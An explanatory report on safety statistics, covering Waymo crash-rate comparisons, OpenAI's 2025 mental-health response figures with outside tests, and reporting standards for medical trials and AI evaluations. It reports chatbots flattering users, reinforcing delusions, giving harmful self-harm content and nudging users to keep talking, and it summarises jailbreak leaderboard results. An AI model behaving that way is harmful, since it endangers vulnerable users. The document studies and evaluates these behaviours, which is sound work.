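| Human benchmark | Human rate | Waymo rate | Waymo compared with humans |
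|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, national | 4.10 | 16.5 | 4 times as high |
| San Francisco crashes, corrected for underreporting | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher |
| Ride-hail crashes reported to a California regulator | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9% lower |
| Ride-hail cars fitted with cameras and sensors | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |

The third row comes from *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), which used data from just under a million Waymo miles and included no statistical tests. Waymo's own rate differs between comparisons because they cover different periods or treat parked cars differently.

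The first benchmark is plainly too low. The last is probably too high, because the sensors also recorded events such as hitting a curb without damaging the car. Kusano and colleagues call the evidence on minor damage inconclusive. About half of Waymo's reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Without those crashes, Waymo's San Francisco rate falls from 16.5 to 8.0, and the 57% increase in the second row becomes a 24% reduction.

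### Correcting for unreported crashes

Injury crashes are easier to compare, but the police still miss many of them. Kusano and colleagues used a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, based on police data, insurance claims and a telephone survey. Dividing the recorded rate of 1.91 by the 68% of crashes that are reported gives a corrected rate of about 2.8. Waymo's rate doesn't need this correction, because the company must report nearly every crash and its cars' sensors detect almost all contact.

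| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate | Waymo rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, as recorded | 1.21 | 0.6 | 54% | 90% reduction to 30% increase |
| Same counties, as recorded | 1.91 | 0.6 | 71% | 18% to 94% |
| National, corrected | 1.76 | 0.6 | 68% | 10% to 93% |
| Same counties, corrected | 2.80 | 0.6 | 80% | 44% to 96% |

For the same counties, the correction raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 71% to 80%, and the number avoided from about 1.3 to 2.2 per million miles. Matching the location has a larger effect on the percentage, raising the uncorrected figure from 54% to 71%.

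The correction for unreported crashes may be wrong for individual cities. California's records contain far fewer damage-only crashes per injury crash than Arizona's, which suggests that reporting habits differ between states. Estimates of the share of damage-only crashes that go unreported range from 60% to 84%, which would make the true human rate for these crashes between 2.5 and just over six times the recorded one.

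Researchers can also keep the human crash rate unadjusted and exclude Waymo's minor crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took this approach in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

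Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68% reduction is probably an underestimate, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects to the small number of crashes and the amount of data cleaning. Sixty-four crashes are enough to support the overall result. If chance affected only Waymo's count, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 60% to 76%. The results for single cities are much less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Kusano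 and colleagues had found a larger reduction in police-reported crashes in San Francisco (71%, from three crashes) than in Phoenix (48%, from twelve). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the newer San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Kusano and colleagues did not compare deaths or serious injuries, because 7.1 million miles were too few. Somewhat more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3 / *n* rule of thumb, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support a claim that its rate of fatal crashes is below one per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026.

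The evidence on serious injuries is better. In December 2025, Waymo's safety page reported 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21, a difference of about 20 crashes per 100 million miles. Because 0.01 is rounded, the relative reduction could be anywhere from about 93% to 98%. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) describes an earlier analysis, covering nearly 100 million miles up to mid-2025, that put the reduction at 91%. Waymo also reports 56 fewer crashes that injured cyclists, an 86% reduction, which implies about 9 crashes instead of 65.

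A large fall in minor crashes does not guarantee an equal fall in deaths, because severe crashes often happen in different ways from minor ones. It therefore helps to know which types of crash became rarer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by six of the same seven Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

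### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a comparison that doesn't depend on whether anyone called the police. When a driver is responsible for a crash, the people they hit can claim against that driver's liability insurance. Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared such claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same regions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives Waymo's totals as nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims.

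The rates in the table are claims per million miles. The human rates are approximate and follow from Waymo's claims and the reported reductions.

| Claim | Waymo | All human-driven cars | Reduction | Newest human-driven cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 0.36 | 3.0 | 88% | 2.5 | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 0.08 | 1.0 | 92% | 0.8 | 90% |

Waymo's cars are fairly new, so comparing them with every car on the road gives the automated driver credit for the advantages of a new car. The second comparison, with the newest human-driven cars, largely removes this credit because those cars also have driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking. Their drivers had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, which explains little of Waymo's advantage. This comparison doesn't control for who the drivers are, and people who buy new cars may drive more carefully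 than average.

Because Waymo had only two injury claims, chance variation in that count alone would allow a reduction anywhere from about 71% to 99% compared with all drivers. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which Waymo didn't have to pay. If a driverless car brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the other driver's insurer may well pay.

### The mix of crash types

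*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crashes instead of crash rates. This doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared the two sets of crashes for 2021 to 2024. Jang repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that appeared under all of them.

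Two differences remained, both in crash types that made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes.

A smaller share doesn't by itself mean fewer crashes, since the share also falls if other types become more common. But the single-vehicle result agrees with the rates from IIHS, which found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. Those reductions imply a ratio of 0.15 / 0.32, or 0.47, which is within Jang's range.

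Jang also compared how often driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles with how often they were rear-ended themselves. The number of times a car is rear-ended is a rough measure of how much it drives in traffic. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were rear-ended, compared with once for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, which gives a similar ratio of 0.15. The 40% reduction is also evidence against the worry that driverless cars avoid crashes by braking so sharply that the drivers behind hit them.

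The comparison includes all companies, but Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. The crash types the language model assigned matched NHTSA's coded data only 74% of the time, and those data can't be used to confirm which crashes involved a turn across another vehicle's path.

Some apparent differences came from how companies run their fleets. They often tow a driverless car after even minor damage because it can't continue on its own. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. No reversing crashes were left once Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

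When Jang checked the crash descriptions, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description never mentioned the police in 46% of the crashes for which a company had named a police agency on its form. If Teoh and colleagues had missed 46% of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study for similar reasons, the true number would be about 119 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would still be about 41% below the human one.

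### Empty cars and chosen roads

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt in a crash. According to Jang, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 44% of crashes where the driverless car carried a passenger, 14% of those where it was empty and 66% of comparable human crashes. Driverless crashes were therefore less likely than human crashes to injure someone, and empty cars account for about 42% of that difference.

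IIHS found that Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Based on Jang's figures, the reduction might have been nearer 70% if every Waymo had carried someone. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample includes other companies and trips with passengers may use different roads from empty ones.

Empty driving also matters for overall crash rates, because robotaxis drive extra miles to reach their passengers, while people driving themselves to work do not. If half of a robotaxi fleet's miles were empty, 1.28 crashes per million miles driven would become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 68% to 37%. A city interested in total crashes needs to know the empty mileage as well as the crash rate.

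Waymo's cars didn't carry passengers on freeways during the IIHS study period, so another common objection is that Waymo chose easier roads. The Inquirer reports that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. But leaving freeways out could bias the result against Waymo, because they usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If the human rate of 4.06 includes freeway driving, the human rate on city streets alone is probably higher. Freeway crashes do happen at higher speeds, though, and these results don't show how Waymo's cars would perform on freeways.

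Waymo also chooses where to operate within each county. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this in an earlier study of 3.8 million miles by comparing Waymo with human claims only from the zip codes where it operated. They found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims for Waymo.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so critics consider it too low a bar. Waymo took a similar view in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it sought a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" and noted that driverless cars would easily pass a test against drivers at their worst. The later crash studies used the average because police records don't separate the miles of careful drivers from everyone else's.

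If impaired and distracted drivers caused a third of human crashes while driving very few of the miles, excluding them would lower the human rate in the IIHS study from 4.06 to about 2.7 and Waymo's reduction from 68% to 53%. Excluding them would eliminate Waymo's advantage only if they caused about 68% of human crashes.

The average driver is the right comparator for a city that expects robotaxis to replace a cross-section of ordinary car trips, including some by drunk drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven taxi needs a comparison with sober professional drivers, and the two ride-hail comparisons for San Francisco gave very different reductions, 9% and 70%. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to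 be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. Perfection is a poor comparator for either decision because neither the city nor the passenger can choose it.

### The RAVE checklist

In 2024, Scanlon and colleagues from universities, insurers and industry published the *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) for studies that compare driverless cars' crash records with a human benchmark. Its fifteen recommendations are grouped under quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation.

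The quality and validity of a comparison depend largely on how well the driverless and human data match. A study that compares every scrape involving a driverless car with only the human crashes reported to police fails this test, however large its sample. Transparency lets outsiders check a company's work. Anyone can download the crash reports that Kusano and colleagues used, but the mileage data come from Waymo. A careful interpretation does not extend a result beyond the cars and roads in the study. Teoh and colleagues, for example, limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied.

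A retrospective study can't establish that a car is safe before it goes on the road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that even afterwards, a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself rule out unreasonable risk. The software also keeps changing, so a rate based on several years of driving may include crashes and miles from versions no longer in use. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage, partly because reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

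## OpenAI's 2025 figures on mental-health conversations

Critics can check Waymo's crash counts because companies have to file public crash reports. Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders depend much more on the developer's own figures. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT had made responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour 65% to 80% less frequent. The announcement covers three areas and measures each in three ways.

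| Area | Fall in undesired responses, estimated from real traffic | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Compliant responses in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (*n* = 677) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (*n* = 630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% (*n* = 507) | 50% → 97% |
| Comparator | August version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Previous version of GPT-5 |

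The headline figure comes from the real-traffic column. OpenAI names the baseline for that figure only in a footnote. It is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, seven weeks before the update. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model. If OpenAI had used their ratings in the headline, it would have announced a reduction of 39% to 52%.

OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the company's "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to good and bad answers in each area. It used these guides both to train the model and to measure the result. A fall in undesired responses therefore shows that the model follows the guides more closely, but it doesn't show how many users experienced less harm.

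The real-traffic figure for self-harm also reflects several changes. OpenAI says it observed the 65% fall as it introduced the new model and "additional safeguards". Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the model.

### Test scores as failure rates

The automated scores are shares of compliant responses. Subtracting them from 100% gives failure rates, which can be compared with the other two columns.

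| Area | Failures before | Failures after | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65 points |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 14 points |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | 47 points |

These tests overstate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. If those cases included the August model's failures, the selection would also have inflated the reduction, because any different model tends to do better on cases the August model failed.

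The addendum gives scores for the August and October models in 13 categories of forbidden content. Twelve scores rose, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The failure rate for extremism therefore rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, a relative increase of 12%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain a change this small.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two models on tests with the same names. The next table shows both sets of scores as failure rates.

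| Test | August → October model, scores published in October | Change | August → October model, scores published in November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% → 7.4% | −90% | 74.9% → 5.6% | −93% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | −95% | 31.2% → 1.4% | −96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% → 6.7% | −47% | 10.7% → 10.7% | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% → 11.0% | −44% | 14.2% → 5.7% | −60% |
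| Extremism | 6.7% → 7.5% | +12% | 7.8% → 2.2% | −72% |

The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance remain large, although the absolute reduction for emotional reliance shrinks from 47 points to 30. The evidence on self-harm is much weaker. On one of the two tests, the update either nearly halved failures or made no difference, depending on which month's scores are used. The worsening on extremism becomes a large improvement.

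OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests might evolve, but it didn't explain why the older ones gave different results. Willison complained that the November document contains "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover. Without knowing the prompts or how many there were, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed the tests or they were too small to give stable results.

### Do the figures fit together?

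The real-traffic and clinician figures are for the same updated model but use different baselines. If they were on one scale, readers could use them to compare the August version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 undesired responses in a set of mental-health conversations. A 39% reduction leaves the October model with 61. If 61 is also what remains after a 65% reduction from the August model, then the August model gave about 174 (61 / 0.35), or 1.7 times as many as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives ratios of 1.4 for self-harm (0.48 / 0.35) and 2.9 for emotional reliance (0.58 / 0.20).

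The clinicians rated difficult conversations, while the other estimate comes from real traffic, so the figures are not on the same scale and this proves nothing about the models. The clinicians also disagreed fairly often, and OpenAI reports that they reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time.

Disagreement of this kind can make a reduction look smaller than it is. Suppose every clinician misjudges 15% of responses, in either direction, which would produce agreement of about 74%. If undesired responses really fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, the clinicians would on average record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. So even if GPT-4o and the August model were equally good, the gap between the clinicians' percentages and the headline figure could come partly from errors in judging and partly from the type of conversation.

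The calculation shows the effect of comparing a new model with a predecessor that was worse than the model before it. In the example, undesired responses rise from 100 to 174 and then fall to 61. The developer can report a 65% reduction, although about two thirds of that fall (74 of 113) only reverses the earlier rise. For someone who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o in July and with the updated model in October, the reduction would be 39%.

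### An outside test of the August model

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning organisation, tested whether GPT-5 gave more harmful responses than GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) dates CCDH's statement to 14 October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the researchers sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 responses (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%).

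The result depends on a fairly broad definition of harm. In a related test that September, described in CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers counted as harmful any information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, and any response that made such behaviour seem normal. Quinn reports that GPT-5 often put warnings beside the risky details. CCDH dismissed these warnings as a "token gesture". A judge who gave credit for warnings, or for leaving out the most dangerous details, might have found a smaller difference or none.

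Chance could also explain the difference. GPT-5's rate is 9.2 points higher, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 21.8 points higher if the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples. By this calculation, the difference is not statistically significant, although MLex summarises the finding as "significantly more harmful responses".

Both models apparently received the same prompts, so a paired analysis, which uses only the prompts on which the models differed, would be better. The totals of 63 and 52 failures are consistent with GPT-5 alone failing on 13 prompts and GPT-4o alone failing on 2, in which case chance would be unlikely to explain the net difference of 11. They are also consistent with counts of 35 and 24, in which case chance could easily explain it.

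In a second result, reported by Quinn, GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its responses and GPT-4o in 9%. That gap is too large to be due to chance. How much harm this does depends on what the chatbot offers next, which could be a more detailed diet plan or help finding a doctor.

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect its early-October improvements and that the researchers had reached GPT-5 through the API, the connection for software developers, rather than through ChatGPT (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*). The first objection is fair if someone uses the study to judge the updated model. But the August model is the baseline for OpenAI's headline claim, so evidence that it was worse than GPT-4o would still matter.

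Independent evidence supports the second objection, though it may not help OpenAI. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the API. For each combination of model and access method, another AI model played a trusting user in 14 conversations, starting from prompts about conspiracies, apparent mania and similar subjects. Two research assistants scored ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, giving stronger examples higher scores.

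| Where the researchers tested | GPT-4o: score for negative behaviour | GPT-5: score for negative behaviour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 12.70 | 1.95 | 85% |
| ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.26 | 69% |

GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5 behaved about the same in both. If CCDH tested both models through the API and the same pattern held for its prompts, testing in ChatGPT would have improved GPT-4o's result more than GPT-5's and widened the gap between them. The pattern may not have held, because CCDH tested for a different kind of harm and used an earlier version of GPT-5.

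GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o in these conversations, and OpenAI's clinicians also preferred it. This doesn't contradict CCDH's finding about direct requests for dangerous information, because a model can become less likely to reinforce a delusion while becoming more likely to answer a question about extreme diets.

### The missing absolute figure

OpenAI published no failure rates for real traffic, so readers can't turn the 65% to 80% reduction into an absolute one. It did estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

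Those shares give the number of relevant messages in a million. How many undesired responses the update prevents then depends on how often the August model failed:

| Area | Relevant messages per million | Prevented if the August model failed 1% of the time | Prevented if it failed 10% of the time | Prevented if it failed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 100 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
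| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 500 | 3.25 | 32.5 | 162.5 |
| Emotional attachment | 300 | 2.4 | 24 | 120 |

The relative reduction stays the same across each row, but the number of undesired responses prevented and the number remaining both vary fiftyfold. For suicidal thoughts, the number remaining ranges from about 2 to 88 per million messages. The test scores can't narrow these ranges, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

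The table also assumes that the reductions apply to exactly these messages. They may not, since OpenAI's mental-health guide also covers less severe signs, such as isolated delusions.

The Decoder applied OpenAI's weekly user estimates to about 800 million users and got 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal thinking. These figures estimate how many people may need a careful answer and don't measure how many got a bad one.

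The prevalence estimates could be far off. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms would account for the whole 0.01% estimate for psychosis and mania. Such errors could also affect the 65% figure, because the company has to find the relevant conversations before it can count the undesired responses in them.

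To supply the absolute figure, OpenAI would need to publish how many conversations it reviewed for each version and how many of those had undesired responses. Those four counts in each area would also let readers calculate a confidence interval for the reduction.

### Later tests

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to independently checking the change from August to October. They compared their early-October API results with results from mid-August on the same 14 starting prompts. An AI judge scored both sets. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive behaviour (such as disagreeing with a delusion or suggesting help). In October, it showed more positive than negative behaviour. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain GPT-5's improvement.

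This supports OpenAI's claim that the model improved greatly, and the timing fits the 3 October update. It can't confirm the 65% or the 80%, because a score for 14 simulated conversations doesn't measure how often the model fails in real ones. The researchers took the reversal as a warning that a model can change completely while its name stays the same.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, partly reversed the gains on the company's own tests. In the November scores, it failed on 11.7% of the mental-health test, about twice the October model's rate but 84% below the August model's. It failed on 5.5% of the emotional-reliance test, about four times the October model's rate but 82% below the August model's. Early measurements in live use suggested slightly better performance on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

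In March 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant introduced new tests that simulate extended conversations. The failure rates on the mental-health test were 16.8% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 1.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The published comparison doesn't include the August or October 2025 models, so it can't be used to extend the original claim to the newer ones.

Another outside test points the other way. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated CCDH's method on several models and found these rates of harmful responses:

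| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% |

Both later models did worse than GPT-5 on every subject. The researchers used the API, so the results don't reflect ChatGPT's other safeguards. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose mental-health chatbot did better than these models in the same test. GPT-5's rates in this test are also well below the 53% that CCDH reported, so the two teams' figures shouldn't go into one before-and-after comparison.

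Even when GPT-4o is the only baseline, the percentage reduction can vary widely between behaviours. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, found that the rate of responses attributing grand significance fell by 85%, from 45.1% for GPT-4o to 6.7% for GPT-5.4. Positive affirmation of the user fell by only 30%, from 88.6% to 61.7%. Reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, rose from 21.7% to 30.0%.

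## Reporting standards for safety measures

OpenAI published no counts for the real-traffic figures in its October 2025 announcement, so readers couldn't work out how many bad responses the update prevented. Medical journals have a checklist meant to prevent such gaps, called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which lists what researchers should include when they publish a randomised trial. It dates from 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version.

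### What medicine asks for

Several CONSORT items bear directly on percentage reductions, and each has an equivalent for an AI safety measure.

| What authors of a trial report | Equivalent for a chatbot's filter |
|---|---|
| The comparator, in enough detail for others to repeat it | The model version, its settings and the other safeguards that were running |
| The comparator as patients actually received it | Logs showing that the filter really was off in the comparison |
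| The result for each group, and the effect with its precision | Counts for both arms and a confidence interval |
| Absolute and relative effects, for yes-or-no outcomes | Both reductions in harmful answers |
| All harms and unintended events in each group | Harmless answers blocked, delays and extra computation |
| Outcomes chosen in advance, and any later changes | The definition of harm and the main analysis, fixed before the test |

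The companion guide *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also recommends that authors justify their choice of comparator, because it influences the size of the effect. The choice also matters ethically, since patients in the control group may miss out on a treatment that works. The framing experiments described earlier show why authors should give both absolute and relative effects.

CONSORT doesn't require authors to define an estimand. Its developers considered adding this but couldn't agree.

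ICH's E9(R1) guideline on estimands describes five ways to handle intercurrent events, such as a user rephrasing a blocked request. In the earlier example, a filter cut harmful answers from 80 to 20 per 1,000 users, but 30 of the blocked users rephrased and got what they wanted.

| How evaluators treat rephrasing | Harmful outcomes without filter | With filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and count the final outcome | 80 | 50 | 37.5% |
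| Count rephrasing itself as a failure | 80 | 50 | 37.5% |
| Count only what happened before it | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| Estimate what would happen if nobody could rephrase | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| Include only the 970 users who would not rephrase | 50 | 20 | 60% |

The last method is hard to use because evaluators would have to guess which users of the unfiltered chatbot would have rephrased their requests if it had blocked them.

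Neither CONSORT nor the estimand guideline is law. The US edition of the guideline, the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), advises researchers to define their targets before the trial, but it isn't binding on the agency or the public. Both documents get their practical force from editors, who can reject a paper, and regulators, who can refuse to approve a drug. In December 2025, six years after ICH finalised the estimand guideline, an industry-sponsored working group was still listing topics in it that needed clarification.

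### Do researchers follow the rules?

Seta, Takahashi and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, read the abstracts of 334 trials that five leading medical journals published in 2016. By then, the FDA had recommended giving both relative and absolute measures, and a version of CONSORT for abstracts had recommended since 2008 that authors report effect sizes.

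| Result in the abstract | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relative measure only | 169 | 51% |
| Absolute measure only | 92 | 28% |
| Raw results only | 58 | 17% |
| Relative and absolute measures | 8 | 2% |
| Raw results with one of the two measures | 7 | 2% |

The 2% figure slightly understates compliance, because readers can usually calculate both measures from raw results. Counting every abstract that gives raw results raises the share to 22%. The full articles may also have reported more than the abstracts did, but many readers see only the abstract.

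Prevention trials were the most likely to give only a relative measure (66%, compared with 41% of treatment trials). Few people in a prevention trial would fall ill even without the intervention, so the relative figure tends to look much larger than the absolute one. The harms that AI safety measures target often have similarly low baseline rates.

There is some evidence that reporting rules help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review found that trials in journals that endorsed the CONSORT guideline reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. Endorsement may not have caused the difference, since the endorsing journals may already have had stricter editors.

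A journal can tell authors to report absolute values without getting them to report both absolute and relative measures. Seta and colleagues could find instructions from the time for only one of the five journals, *JAMA*, which told authors to give absolute values. In *JAMA*, 58% of abstracts gave only an absolute measure, compared with 10% in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But only 3 of *JAMA*'s 64 abstracts gave both, so many authors there left out the relative figure instead of the absolute one.

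### Rules and proposals for AI

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wants developers to report results from before and after mitigation. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can look safe merely because it lacks dangerous knowledge, in which case its developer learns little about whether the same safeguards would work on a more capable model. Of the four models they used to illustrate this, OpenAI's o1 answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, both models complied less than 15% of the time. If the safeguards had failed, o1 could have revealed more dangerous knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

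The share of questions that o1 can answer and the share of dangerous requests it complies with are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a percentage reduction. Measuring a reduction requires the same requests and the same judge before and after mitigation. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards and used the chemistry questions as a substitute. They recommend that government institutes get such access, but their recommendations don't cover statistical uncertainty or downsides for ordinary users.

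*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of a pass mark that FAR.AI has also published, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no well-known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. The researchers tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields.

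| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's rate is 71% lower than Grok's for random attacks but only 40% lower for expert ones, which is a good reason to report results for more than one level of attack. The two zero results don't rule out weaknesses, because the tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Attacks of that kind beat most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

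The standard applies to the finished system, so a developer can meet it without showing how much any safeguard contributes. A model that refused every request would pass. A pass mark can also obscure changes between versions. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none of these, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

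*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects existing test results and flags missing information. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format, was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Taking the "before" score from one organisation and the "after" score from another could therefore create a false reduction in harm or hide a real one.

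Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields on an Evaluation Card blank because earlier forms and checklists created extra work and few people used them. The tool fills in what it can from published sources, which makes gaps visible but can't recover a comparison baseline that a developer never named.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would have to list every safety claim in a paper, its scope and the material others need to check it. In one of the paper's examples, authors who claim that a training method reduces toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model would have to provide the base model as well as the training settings and evaluation code. Authors would also have to describe uncertainty from causes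 such as limited access or later changes to the model. Parts of the proposal's design follow STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations.

Even if NeurIPS adopted the proposal, it would apply only to papers submitted there. Developers usually report how much their safety measures reduce harm in system cards and announcements, which don't need an editor's approval.

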